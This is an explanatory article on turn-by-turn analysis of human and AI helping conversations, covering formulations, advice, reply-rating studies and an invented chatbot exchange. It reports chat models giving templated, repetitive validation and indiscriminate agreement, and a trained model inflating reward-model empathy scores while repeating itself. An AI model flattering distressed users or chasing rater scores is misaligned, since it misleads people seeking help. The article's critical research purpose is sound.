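# Turn-by-turn analysis of how AI dialogue differs from human helping conversations

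## Helping conversations and the units used to study them

In a helping conversation, one party brings a personal trouble and the other party's task is to help. Psychotherapy is the best-known example. Other examples are counselling, helplines and peer support, and Scarvaglieri, Muntigl and Graf (2024), in *Innovative studies in organized helping*, also include coaching and mediation. Turn-by-turn analysis follows these conversations one contribution at a time, examining what each contribution does, how the other party takes it, and how the conversation changes as a result.

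Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now hold conversations of this kind with people in distress. A model's reply to a sad message can look kind and sensible on its own, but a reader cannot tell from it whether the model would detect that its advice had missed the point or that the person had stopped answering its questions. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) argue that correct answers are not enough to make a reliable conversation partner, because the answers also have to contribute to a dialogue that unfolds over several turns. They tested five models on maths questions, not counselling, and found that the models became harder to predict once the user queried a first answer. This raises the question of whether something similar happens when people talk about their troubles, and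 whether the methods that researchers built for human helpers can detect it.

### Turns and sequences

A turn is one party's contribution before the other party speaks or writes. In speech, both parties help determine where a turn ends. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson showed that speakers talk in a way that lets listeners foresee a possible stopping place, and that a listener who starts talking there can determine where the speaker stops. They also listed therapy sessions, debates and trials among the settings whose turn-taking differs from that of ordinary conversation. Turn-taking in a typed chat with a chatbot is simpler because the writer ends the turn by pressing a key. Nobody can say "mm hm" halfway through a paragraph or interrupt bad advice, so a chat log lacks the overlaps and half-second silences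 that analysts of speech carefully transcribe.

Analysts are most interested in the action a turn performs, which may not be clear from the words alone. Heritage, in *Conversation Analysis*, gives the example of a person saying that someone has just vandalized their car. This could be a complaint, a request for help or an excuse for being late. The listener has to decide on the spot, and their reply, such as offering a lift or saying "don't worry about it", shows how they understood it.

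Some utterances call for a particular kind of reply. In *Opening up Closings*, Schegloff and Sacks named this basic unit the adjacency pair. It consists of two adjacent utterances by different speakers, in a fixed order and of matching types: a question and its answer, a greeting and a greeting, an offer and its acceptance or refusal. Their rule is that once a speaker has recognisably produced the first part, they should stop and the next speaker should supply a fitting second part. The rule is easiest to see when somebody breaks it. Heritage describes how people notice a missing reply, repeat the question, complain, or infer that the other person is being rude or would prefer to hide something. If a client answers a question about drinking with a remark about the weather, for example, the therapist may infer that the client doesn't want to discuss drinking.

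A sequence is a run of turns connected in this way, and in therapy it is often longer than two turns. *Doing-together with words* uses a model from the sociologist Anssi Peräkylä that has four places: a prior action, the target action the analyst wants to study, the response to it, and a further action that closes the exchange. If the target is a therapist's interpretation, the analyst also needs the client's story that came before it, the client's reaction, and what the therapist did with that reaction. Peräkylä thinks this matters to treatment because each speaker has to deal in some way with the experience the last speaker put into words. Over a few turns, the experience itself may change.

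The principle that makes all this workable is that a speaker's next turn shows how they took the last one. Heritage illustrates it with a recording of a community nurse visiting a new mother at home. The baby is chewing on something, and the nurse remarks, "He's enjoying that, isn't he." The mother replies, "He's not hungry", and explains that he has just had his bottle. She has treated a pleasant remark as possible criticism of how she feeds her child. The father, who was also in the room, had simply agreed with the nurse. Nothing in the nurse's words settles which of them heard her correctly, and an observer who scored her remark by itself would probably have filed it under small talk. The nurse, for her part, can tell from the mother's answer how the remark went down, and she has the next turn in which to put it right. (In the recording she moves on to the brand of formula.)

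Speakers have to show each other, turn by turn, how they understand what is going on, and an analyst can use the same displays to check an interpretation of any turn. Sacks and colleagues called this a "proof procedure". It is limited because the next speaker quite often displays more understanding than they have.

### Two research traditions

Conversation analysis is the close study of recorded talk. It grew out of lectures that Harvey Sacks began giving at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1964. According to Heritage, Sacks worked like a naturalist, collecting specimens of talk and describing the surroundings in which he found them. He and Schegloff used recordings of conversations that no researcher had set up, partly because invented examples contain only what their inventor and audience already find plausible, and partly because other people can go back and check a recording.

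The work is inductive. Clift and Mandelbaum (2024), in *Discovering a Candidate Phenomenon*, trace it to what Sacks called "unmotivated looking", which means examining data without a hypothesis to find something worth pursuing. An analyst who notices a practice, such as a way of beginning a reply with "well", collects more cases and asks whether it recurs, where in a turn or sequence it falls, and what difference it makes. Sacks opposed coding talk into categories. He thought that a scheme drawn up in advance presupposes what the researcher will find and loses the detail that makes a piece of talk work.

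In process coding, researchers write a manual of categories, such as question, reflection and advice, and trained coders assign each turn or segment of a session to one of them. *CACTI*, a paper about software for this kind of work, says the systematic study of communication in therapy is more than seventy years old and attributes its spread to cheap audio recording. Coders count how often each behaviour occurs or rate how strong it is. Researchers can then test whether these measures are associated with better outcomes, whether training changed how clinicians talk, or whether a therapist stuck to the treatment the trial was meant to test. They couldn't answer these questions by closely reading a single excerpt.

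Process coding can record the order of turns, as conversation analysis does, as well as count them. *Development of the therapeutic language coding system (SICOLENTE)* compared what cognitive and systemic therapists did immediately after a client mentioned an improvement. In this study, systemic therapy gave more time to what was going well. The probability that the therapist stayed with the improvement was .47 in the systemic therapy and .35 in the cognitive therapy, and the probability of turning to the client's problem instead was .03 and .16, respectively. Process coding and conversation analysis differ mainly in who decides what a turn was doing. In process coding, the coder decides, using a manual, while a conversation analyst looks for evidence of how the participants themselves understood the turn.

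Researchers disagree about how much the choice of unit matters in practice. Peräkylä and Buchholz (2021), in *Talking and Cure*, recall that some therapy researchers began working with conversation analysts because they found counts of words, topics and pauses too crude to capture what makes talk therapeutic. Elliott et al. (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, give this view some support. Their meta-analysis pooled 43 samples and found virtually no relation between how well therapy worked and the presence of empathic reflections, in which the therapist says back what the client seems to feel. They argue that researchers should look instead at whether a reflection came at an opening the client had offered, and whether the therapist adjusted when the client said it was wrong. They may be right, but the same result would appear if reflections made little difference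 wherever they came, and counting reflections cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Conversation analysis provides detail, but a few closely studied excerpts do not establish how common a practice is or whether the clients got better. When analysts try to quantify their observations, they also face the difficulty coders have long had in getting two people to agree. In *Empathy, Challenge, and Psychophysiological Activation in Therapist–Client Interaction*, experienced conversation analysts coded therapists' turns for a quantitative study. The paper acknowledges that judging each turn against the one before makes reliable coding harder, but argues that the freedom this gives coders also lets them take the participants' point of view.

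### Formulation, repair and the alliance

Each tradition has supplied terms that researchers now apply to chatbots. Conversation analysis supplied the formulation, a turn that states the gist or upshot of what the other person has said and invites them to confirm or reject it. A formulation is never quite neutral because, as *Treatment decision making in psychiatry* points out, it keeps some of the other person's words and drops or alters others, so it matters that the client can object.

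Conversational repair is the set of practices speakers use to deal with trouble in hearing, speaking or understanding. It ranges from a quick "sorry?" to a speaker realising, a turn or two later, that the other person misunderstood and going back to explain.

Bordin (1979), in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, argued that the working alliance, an idea from psychoanalysis, applied to every school of psychotherapy. He defined the alliance by agreement on goals, the assignment of tasks, and the development of a bond. He expected different schools to call for different kinds of alliance, but predicted that the strength of the alliance, more than its kind, would be the major factor in whether clients changed.

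An alliance rupture is a strain or breakdown in the working relationship between client and clinician. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* describes it as a momentary deterioration, which may begin with poor collaboration on goals and tasks or with tension in the bond, and treats some ruptures as inevitable. Restoring a strained alliance is called rupture resolution. Clinicians often call this "repairing" a rupture, which can be confused with conversational repair, the fixing of problems in hearing or understanding. Either problem can occur without the other, since a client can mishear a question and ask for it again without any strain, or understand a remark perfectly and be hurt by it.

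### ELIZA and the chat models

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described the first program to imitate a reflecting therapist, which predates most of this vocabulary. The program scanned each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and applied a rule attached to it. A typical rule split the sentence into pieces and placed some of them after a stock phrase. For example, a rule could turn "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, whatever they meant. If the program found no keyword, it could reply with a remark such as "Please go on".

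When the user typed a sentence in which "my" was the top keyword, the program stored an altered copy of it. If the user later typed something with no keyword, the program might print that copy after the words "Earlier you said your". The user could easily think the reply came from a therapist who had been considering the earlier remark, but the program used it because it had found no keyword in the latest message.

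Weizenbaum modeled ELIZA on Rogerian therapists, followers of Carl Rogers who reflect a client's words back and give little direction, because a psychiatrist can seem to know nothing about the world without looking foolish. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the remark has a purpose and so supplies the understanding. Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that the program was not human. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), he set out to build a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, including how it is interpreted and misinterpreted, not a chatbot, and the program's fame obscured that purpose.

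ELIZA is a hard case for the proof procedure because analysts ordinarily treat a fitting reply as a display of understanding. ELIZA reused the user's own words with the pronouns changed, so its replies fitted the previous turns rather well. Its lack of understanding was more likely to show over a longer series of turns. A user who told ELIZA that it had misunderstood would get another keyword reply, because the program kept no record of the user's meaning to correct.

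Developers of present-day chat models first train a neural network on a very large amount of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. A network with only this training will continue a recipe or a quarrel as readily as a counselling session. The developers then tune it to behave as an assistant, commonly by training it on examples of good replies and then on comparisons of replies. People, or other models following written instructions, compare candidate replies to the same message, and the developers adjust the network to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. The conversation so far is part of the input, up to a length limit, so a chat model can take up a correction from ten turns back, which ELIZA could not do. Some training now uses longer exchanges, but the people or models making the comparisons usually judge a single reply, without seeing what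 the person would have written next.

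## Ratings of single replies and what they leave out

Most studies that compare human and AI helpers resemble the comparisons developers use to train models. Researchers take a message from someone in distress, collect one reply from a person and one from a model, hide who wrote which, and ask people to score them. A single-response rating is a score or preference that someone gives to one reply without seeing what follows it. Models have done very well on these ratings.

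### The reply-rating studies

In an early example from general medicine, Ayers and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to rate ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to 195 patient questions from an online forum. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that the clinicians judged 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians', and preferred ChatGPT in 78.6% of evaluations.

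*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) gathered 15 such studies from health care. In 13 of them the AI scored significantly higher on empathy, and both exceptions were in dermatology. Pooling the studies with usable data gave the AI an advantage of 0.87 standard deviations, or roughly two points on a ten-point scale. The measurements were rather crude, because all but one of the studies used an unvalidated measure of empathy, often a single question, and the raters were stand-ins for the patients who had asked the questions. The length of the replies may also matter. When Soroudi (2024) had medical students compare ChatGPT with plastic surgeons and other clinicians, they rated ChatGPT's full answers as more empathetic than the clinicians' answers, but its brief ones did not score significantly higher.

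*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) sampled 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a collection of questions that members of the public had posted online and licensed therapists had answered. It paired a therapist's answer to each question with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Each of 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists read three questions with both answers. They rated whether each answer was clear, supportive and respectful, whether it answered the question, and how much they liked it overall. The public rated all three models' answers above the therapists' answers on every measure. The therapists who rated the answers leaned the same way, but this evidence is weaker because there were so few of them.

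Raters could like a chatbot's answer without wanting a chatbot as their therapist. About three quarters of the public said they would rather take such questions to a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists were "extremely unlikely" to recommend a chatbot for the sort of advice given in a therapy session. Wang and colleagues also point out that the therapists were writing for a public message board rather than talking to their own clients. The models' answers were also longer than the therapists'.

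The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies in the journal *Emotion*, with 1,233 participants in total, on everyday upsets such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. In situations involving anger or fear, participants found messages from ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro more supportive than messages from people. For sadness, the two worked equally well. The researchers found that adding or removing a line that acknowledged the person's feelings made no difference to how helpful the message was. Specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a practical next step, improved how people felt whether a human or a model had written them.

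The pattern also holds for narrower skills. In *Skill but not Effort Drive GPT Overperformance over Humans in Cognitive Reframing*, a project with 3,740 participants, third parties judged GPT-4 better than trained humans at finding less upsetting ways to see a made-up situation.

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, repeated the usual comparison, then analysed the replies' content. Three models and writers with a psychology background answered 101 Reddit posts. Raters gave the humans an average of 3.71 for empathy and the models between 4.14 and 4.20. The researchers then labelled each phrase with one of ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, validation (telling someone their feelings make sense) or advice. They found that 83–90% of the models' replies followed one template of paraphrasing and validation, sometimes with a line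 of sympathy, followed by advice and information, with more reassurance along the way. The template covered 81–92% of the text in those replies. People seem to like this template when they see it once, and a rater who reads one reply can't tell that the next will follow it too.

### What the format measures, and what it changes

Single-response rating is a good way to study wording. Every helper answers the same message, so nobody gets an easier client. Raters needn't know who wrote a reply. This matters because, as Gueorguieva and colleagues note, people rate the same reply as less empathic if they believe an AI wrote it. Researchers can change one sentence and see whether the score changes. The method also works at scale. For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), three experts with psychiatric training assessed replies across 1,000 conversations. Raters can often tell from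 the reply alone if it is rude, muddled or plainly dangerous.

The format also affects what the helper writes. *CARE-MH* (2026) reproduces the prompt from CounselBench, a test of counselling replies, which instructs the model to give a single response, "assuming there will be no further interaction". A model that follows this instruction has little reason to ask the client anything. Even without it, replies to forum posts tend to become small essays that have to cover everything at once. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo asked a question in 5.9% of the replies they collected, Llama 3.1 in 10.9% and Qwen 2.5 in fewer than 1%.

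In *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and De Choudhury (2025) had AI models answer 24,114 Reddit posts and compared the answers with the community's own. The AI replies scored 19% higher on an automatic measure of empathy. But when the researchers read a sample of 50 posts with their replies, they found back-and-forth among people that the AI replies lacked. Community members asked follow-up questions so that they could give better-informed answers, and the original posters often came back to thank them.

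Models do ask questions in longer support conversations. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found questions in 25–34% of the models' turns, compared with 42% of human supporters' turns. The study used different models, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the one-reply format probably explains some of the lack of questions in single replies. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) argues that this format also makes it hard to generalize a good result to a whole session.

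### When people rate a whole conversation

In *The Illusion of Empathy* (2024), Liu, Giorgi and colleagues analysed 155 complete text conversations, 96 with a chatbot and 59 between two people, and found more mixed results. The participants, recruited online, each read a news article and wrote about it before discussing it with their partner. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with instructions to act like a highly empathetic person and write no more than two sentences at a time.

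Participants rated their partner's "genuine empathy" on a scale of 1 to 7, giving humans an average of 5.42 and chatbots 4.04. Humans also scored higher on six more detailed questions, such as whether the partner could see the participant's point of view. Feelings of closeness did not differ. However, chatbots scored higher on conversation quality, which Liu and colleagues measured in only one of their two datasets. This advantage was largest when participants saw little empathy in their partner, because they rated such conversations poorly with humans but still fairly well with chatbots.

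The study can't establish that chatbots seem empathic in one reply but stop seeming so over several, because it differs from the reply-rating studies in too many other ways. The raters had taken part in the conversation themselves, and they were discussing the news rather than a personal problem. The chatbot's messages began with "Bot:", and asking about "genuine" empathy invites people to consider whether a program can have any.

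Liu and colleagues partly addressed the label's effect by having GPT-4o rate the conversations without being told which partner was the chatbot. It also rated the chatbots lower than the humans, at 4.10 against 4.98. But its scores barely correlated with the participants' scores (0.07), so it may have reached a similar average for different reasons. An automatic classifier, using a scale from 0 to 2, scored the chatbots higher than the humans for emotional reactions (0.52 against 0.32) and lower for interpreting the other person's feelings (0.07 against 0.31). That could fit a partner who is warm but doesn't follow the other person very closely, although the classifier was trained on mental health posts and these chats were about the news.

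### An invented exchange

The following invented exchange shows how a conversation can go wrong while each reply looks fine. A client writes to a chatbot late at night: "I've been sleeping badly since Dad moved in with us in March. He gets up at about three most nights and I lie there listening for him. I'm not angry with him. I just don't know how long I can keep this up."

The helper answers, "That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that you feel worn down. A regular bedtime and an hour without screens can make a real difference. How long has this been going on?"

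"Since March," the client writes. "I can get to sleep fine, it's that I'm listening in case he falls on the stairs."

"It's understandable to feel anxious at night," the helper replies, "and your worry shows how much you care. Slow breathing can calm your mind before bed. You could breathe in for four counts and out for six. Would you like to try that tonight?"

The client writes, "I suppose. He did fall in June though."

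"I'm so sorry, that must have been frightening. Your feelings are valid. You can't look after him if you don't look after yourself, so could you set aside twenty minutes a day just for you?"

"Maybe. Thanks."

"You're very welcome. You're doing an amazing job, and it's okay to find this hard. I'm here whenever you want to talk."

All four replies would probably do well if rated separately on the questions Wang and colleagues used. They are clear, kind and respectful, and three contain the specific suggestions that participants in the *Emotion* studies found helpful. Nothing in them appears false or unsafe.

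Someone reading in sequence would first notice that the helper asks how long this has been going on just after the client has said. The client politely answers again, then corrects the helper by saying that falling asleep isn't the problem. The helper's next reply still offers a bedtime breathing exercise, which is advice for falling asleep. "I suppose" is a weak way to accept a suggestion, and the "though" that follows introduces the fall in June as a reservation. The helper responds to the fright but asks nothing about the fall or the stairs, and it never addresses the client's first worry, about how long they can keep going.

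A process coder would record validation in all four replies and advice in three. Over the same exchange, the client's turns shrink from 43 words to 19, then 8, then 2. This decline is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because people also write less when they are tired, satisfied or interrupted, as this client might be if their father had just got up again. The client's unheeded correction is stronger evidence, because the second piece of advice had the same fault the client had pointed out in the first.

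A better second reply might have been a formulation of the client's point: "So you're really on watch, in case he falls?" Rated on its own, it would probably score worse than the breathing exercise, since it gives no comfort and suggests nothing to do. Its value depends on the client's next turn. They might say yes and describe the stairs, or say no and explain what keeps them awake, and either way the helper would have better information for the next reply.

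### Showing raters the conversation so far

An obvious way to improve single-response rating is to show raters the earlier turns. *HEART* (2026) describes a benchmark, or standard test, that does this with 300 unfinished support conversations. Twelve people and 16 models wrote possible next replies. Raters who could read the conversation so far then chose between pairs of replies without knowing who had written them. When one reply was by a human and the other by a model, raters chose the model's 46.8% of the time and the human's 35.8%, with the rest tied. Humans were still better at naming tension, reframing a problem and shifting tone, particularly when the person seeking help was resistant. Only 20 of the 300 conversations were written to include such resistance, so the finding about resistant help-seekers rests on few cases.

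These results answer part of the objection. Raters who saw the conversation history still tended to prefer the models, so missing context can't fully explain the models' success. A rater with the history can see that the client already said "March". The table lists the failures that the earlier turns reveal.

| Failure | What a rater would need to see | Do the earlier turns supply it? |
|---|---|---|
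| Asking what the client has already answered | The client's earlier answer | Yes |
| Ignoring a correction | The misunderstanding and the client's correction | Yes |
| Validating for the fifth time in a row | The helper's own previous replies | Yes, if the same helper wrote them |
| Advising too early | What the helper knows so far, and how the client takes the advice | Partly |
| Causing the client to draw back | The client's next turns | No |
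| Failing to recover from a reply that went badly | The client's reaction and the helper's turn after it | No |

The condition on repeated validation matters because in *HEART* a model joins a conversation that somebody else has been having, so it has had no chance to repeat itself. Zhan and colleagues excluded such replies when they measured repetition, and used 322 conversations in which people had sought support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. When a model used a tactic in one turn, it used the same tactic in the next with a probability between 0.50 and 0.56. For human supporters, in a separate set of 50 conversations, the probability was 0.27.

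Part of that gap arises simply because models that give advice in 64–89% of their turns will often give it twice in a row. But having just used a tactic also made the models much more likely to use it again, while it made little difference for human supporters. A common automatic measure of similarity in meaning did not detect this difference, scoring consecutive turns at about 0.86 for both humans and models. In the 69 conversations where users had filled in a questionnaire, more repetition was modestly correlated with less willingness to use the chatbot again (−0.29). Repetition was not significantly related to answers to the other three satisfaction questions.

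A judge may not use the conversation history even when it is available. Zhan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to earn high scores from a second model, which had learned from more than 36,000 comparisons of counselling replies. The scoring model received the conversation so far along with each new reply. Training raised the small model's empathy rating, given by a third model, from 3.75 to 4.62 out of 5, but it also raised the probability of repeating a tactic from 0.57 to 0.67. The replies had grown from 75 words to 205, which gave them more tactics to repeat. When the researchers added a reward for departing from the previous turn's tactics, repetition fell to 0.42 and the empathy rating was 4.67, so the repetition was not necessary for a good score.

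A rater can't tell from the earlier turns how a reply would have affected the rest of the conversation. Zhan and colleagues had this problem when they tested their trained models on the 50 human conversations. They gave each model the original exchange up to a certain point and collected its next reply, but they couldn't continue from there because the client's next message was a response to what the human supporter had said. Likewise, in the invented exchange, the client's "I suppose" responds to the breathing exercise and wouldn't make sense as a reply to the formulation.

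*HEART* contains an example of the same problem. Its candidate replies included those from the original dataset of support conversations, which ranked last, winning 11.2% of their comparisons. They may have been poor replies, but raters judged them by how well they seemed to continue the conversation, without knowing how the person receiving them had responded.

To observe that response, researchers need people to talk with the model for a while. In *MATE*, Hong, Choi and colleagues (2025) had 82 young Korean adults talk with GPT-4o, though to get acquainted by exchanging personal disclosures rather than to seek help. Each participant worked through 33 questions in three stages of about 15 minutes and rated their closeness to the chatbot after each stage. The first 29 used the ordinary model. In interviews afterwards, several said its validation had come to seem generic or hollow as they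 noticed the same kind of response to whatever they said.

For the other 53 participants, the model criticised and rewrote each reply before sending it, to sound more natural and agree less indiscriminately. After the first stage, these participants felt closer to the chatbot than the first group had (2.87 versus 2.26 on a seven-point scale). By the third stage the difference was no longer significant, and some were calling the chatbot insincere or overwhelmingly positive. If Hong and colleagues had stopped after 15 minutes, they would have recorded an improvement. The two groups took part in separate studies and the rewriting changed several things at once, so it is uncertain why the difference faded.

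Hong and colleagues also checked whether an established automatic measure of empathy in single replies would have detected the complaints. It gave similar scores to the conversations of 20 people who had found the chatbot's empathy hollow or excessive and those of nine who had not. The groups were small and the conversations had been translated from Korean for this check, so the measure could have missed a real difference.

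## Close transcript analysis of human and AI helpers

Participants in Hong and colleagues' study found the chatbot's validation hollow only after they had talked with it for a while. Finding out what in the conversations gave them that impression requires reading the transcripts closely. Conversation analysts have done this with human helpers for decades. They have paid particular attention to how helpers rephrase what a person has said and how they give advice to someone who is describing their troubles, both of which chatbots do constantly.

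### How therapists formulate what clients say

Heritage and Watson (1979), in *Formulations as conversational objects*, observed that people sometimes pause in a conversation to state what they have been saying. Such a formulation can summarise the other person's talk (its gist) or draw an implication from it (its upshot). Both are the first part of an adjacency pair, in which confirming takes less work than disagreeing. Analysts call this a "preference" for agreement, a term that describes the format of the exchange rather than what the person privately wants.

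*Diagnostic formulations in psychotherapy* (Antaki, Barnes and Leudar, 2005) reprints one of Heritage and Watson's examples. An interviewee says that "we" have never hesitated to act where freedom is being abused, and the interviewer suggests this means they might use the law against unions again. "Not necessarily against unions", the interviewee answers, then explains at some length that they would act against any body that abused its responsibilities and aren't looking for trouble with the unions. By stating the implication and then stopping, the interviewer gave the interviewee a specific claim to reject and a chance to reject it.

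People usually don't mind what a gist leaves out or rephrases. Antaki and colleagues explain that formulations tend to cause more trouble in institutions, where one party needs to use the other's words for a particular purpose. In the radio phone-ins that Ian Hutchby studied, the host has to turn what a caller said into a topic for the audience. A negotiator wants to describe the other side's offer to their own advantage. *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions* compares formulations in psychiatric and television interviews, and finds that television interviewers use them to clarify, transform or challenge a guest's statements. A therapist's purpose is to find something psychological in an account of everyday life.

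An exchange from Antaki and colleagues' recordings shows how much a therapist can change in one turn. A client says that he wants more freedom, then begins another clause with "but" and stops. More than two seconds pass before the therapist asks what he wants the freedom for. The client lists sailing, walking and meeting people, and adds that it's simple stuff, really. The therapist tells him he can have all those things, but that something in his life (the recording is unclear here) has a different purpose at the moment. The client could reply at this point, but he says nothing for 1.3 seconds.

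The therapist then begins a formulation with "what you're saying is" and says that the client wants to fill his days with things he loves doing once he has got his life sorted out. After half a second, the client quietly says "yes".

The therapist's version omits sailing, walking and company, as well as freedom, which the client mentioned first. The simple stuff becomes things he loves, although the transcriber put "love" in brackets to mark it as a best guess. The largest addition is the condition that his life needs sorting out first, which nothing the client says in the extract suggests. It resembles the point the therapist had just made, that he can have these things but something else comes first for now. The client had met that point with silence, but in the formulation the therapist presents it as something he said himself.

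Antaki and colleagues treat the client's acceptance as a success for the therapist, who has transformed the client's experience as well as summarising it. They may be reading too much into the "yes". Agreeing is the easy response to a formulation, and a quiet "yes" after a pause is about the weakest form of agreement. The client may have recognised himself in the new version, or he may not have thought it was worth arguing about. The extract ends at the "yes", so we can't see whether he later talked in his own words about sorting out his life, which would be much better evidence.

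Formulations also help therapists manage a session. In cognitive behavioural therapy, the therapist and client first agree on a list of problems to work through later. One client in the recordings gives a complicated account of her tablets, which a psychiatric nurse had told her not to take after six o'clock because they were slightly stimulating, while her doctor said they weren't a stimulant at all. The therapist proposes "no bedtime routine" and "sleep" as two separate problems, leaving out the conflicting advice, and the client agrees. As Antaki and colleagues put it, a formulation can show clients that someone is listening while putting on record a version without the parts they may think matter.

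Sometimes the omission is deliberate tact. Another client describes hearing a voice that is nasty and menacing. The therapist replies that the voice doesn't speak in long sentences, then, but just repeats the odd word. Someone rating only this reply would probably score it low for empathy. Antaki and colleagues read it as discretion, because the therapist is still taking a history and uses neutral wording to postpone distressing material until there is time to deal with it. They may be right about the therapist's purpose, but the client immediately goes on to talk about hitting someone and losing his temper, so he may have been waiting for a response to the distress.

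The same client later rejects a formulation. The therapist has asked how he came to be in Ward 22, and about twenty minutes into a confusing account she suggests that he is there because he hit the person who took him to court. He says no, that was a different guy, and Barry was the one who shouted abuse. Antaki and colleagues argue that the therapist wanted to know whether he was in hospital under the Mental Health Act, the law that allows compulsory treatment, and that her tactful wording let him answer a more innocent question. She never mentions the Act, so their reading relies on knowing how psychiatric wards work. It is much easier to see that his rejection corrected her confusion of two people and let her know that she still had no answer about the ward.

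### Advice to someone telling a trouble

Gail Jefferson and John Lee studied what happens when someone describing a trouble is given advice. Holmes, Toerien and Jackson (2017), in *The interactional bind of "Just [do X]"*, explain their argument that a person who describes a trouble casts the other person as a listener. If the listener gives advice, they propose different roles, adviser and advised, and the conversation starts to resemble what Jefferson and Lee called a "service encounter", in which one party brings a problem for the other to solve. Attention moves from the person to the problem. The teller commonly resists, and this may have little to do with the quality of the advice, since accepting it would mean giving up the role of someone with a trouble to tell.

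Holmes and colleagues follow this through a telephone call between two American friends. Katharine has received a very bad score on the law school admission test. Jenny asks whether somebody called Dave has his score back, then whether Katharine will retake the test. Katharine says no, and when Jenny asks why not, she says she doesn't really want to. She mentions that she has stopped crying, that she was hysterical, and that she had put in a lot of work. Each remark gives Jenny a chance to respond to Katharine's feelings. Katharine says she probably won't go to law school, at least not now, and Jenny asks why she doesn't try the test again. Katharine doesn't know if she could put herself through it. Jenny then suggests that she "just study differently this time".

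The word "just" makes the advice harder to take, according to Holmes and colleagues. It presents the solution as easy. If Katharine accepts it, she also accepts that her trouble was a small one and that she had somehow failed to think of a simple remedy. If she refuses, she is turning down something that would cost her almost nothing. Jenny probably meant the word to soften the suggestion. (The first author noticed the pattern in the recordings after getting into the same bind himself.)

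Professional helpers have more reason than Jenny to give advice, but they meet resistance too. *Doing being a good parent in the pediatric clinic* (Ranzani, 2024) credits John Heritage and Sue Sefi with the first groundbreaking study of how people deliver and receive advice in health care. Their 1992 paper used recordings of British health visitors, nurses who call on new mothers at home. A mother could resist advice without arguing, either by saying "mm" or "yeah", which acknowledges advice without taking it up, or by replying that she already knew. The mother who answered a remark about her chewing baby by mentioning his bottle was similarly defending her competence, although the nurse hadn't advised her to do anything.

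Resistance of this kind is easy to overlook in a chat log. A user who types "ok, thanks" may have found the advice useful or may be closing the subject, so anyone who counts all such replies as agreement will overestimate how much advice people accept. The "I suppose" in the invented exchange about the sleepless carer is fairly clearly resistance because a reservation follows it, but many replies have no follow-up that clarifies them.

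Helpers can still give advice. Jefferson and Lee's argument is about people telling troubles, and somebody who contacts a helpline or opens a chatbot may well want a solution. Feo (2012), in *Asymmetry in interaction on a men's relationship counselling helpline*, treats telling a trouble and receiving a service as competing concerns within the same calls. The helper therefore has to work out during the call which of the two the caller is doing.

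*Paths of Resistance* examines 48 conversations between college friends, chosen from a larger study because the person with the problem rated the advice as less satisfying than other participants rated theirs. These ratings link the transcripts to how recipients felt, which most conversation analysis doesn't attempt. But patterns in these conversations might be just as common in those where the advice was more satisfying, and a researcher would need to compare both kinds to tell.

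### Conversation analyses of talk with machines

In the late 1960s Harold Garfinkel, the sociologist whose work on everyday reasoning led to conversation analysis, saw that conversational programs such as ELIZA could help researchers study how people make sense of the social world, but he published nothing on it. In 1987 Lucy Suchman published an influential study of people struggling with the help system of a complicated photocopier. She used recordings to show that users worked out what to do next as they went, drawing on plans as one resource among others, whereas designers had supposed that users followed a plan in their heads.

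In *AI in situated action*, Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2024) tell this history and review 53 publications that apply conversation analysis, or Garfinkel's related approach, to AI, which they define broadly enough to include robots, voice interfaces and self-driving vehicles. The main themes are how people open and close an interaction with a machine, what happens when communication fails, and the role of gesture, gaze and other nonverbal behaviour. None of these themes is about helping someone with a personal trouble. Mlynář and colleagues submitted the review in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT came out, so it could contain little about talk with large language models.

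Newer work has done little to fill the gap. *Everything Counts* (2025) is about speech with voice agents. Waring and Lee (2026), in *Conversation analysis for artificial intelligence*, deal with language models, but in a journal of research methods for applied linguistics. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes support as something users and chatbots produce together through validation, prompts to reflect, and companionship. However, it studies what people wrote on Reddit about their chatbots, so it can show how users interpret these conversations but not how the conversations went. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) examines emotionally and ethically charged conversations over several turns, and notes that most earlier research had studied single replies, broad categories of risk, or how users fared afterwards.

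Concannon, Roberts and Tomalin (2023) deal more directly with helping in *An Interactional Account of Empathy in Human-Machine Communication*. They argue that empathy is something two people do together, and that common measures assess only the person who is supposed to have it. They draw on a study of medical consultations in which patients seldom stated an emotion outright. Patients instead mentioned events from which the doctor could infer one, and were more likely to say how they felt if the doctor invited them to go on. A helper who answers such a hint with information passes up the chance to invite the person to say more, perhaps without noticing it.

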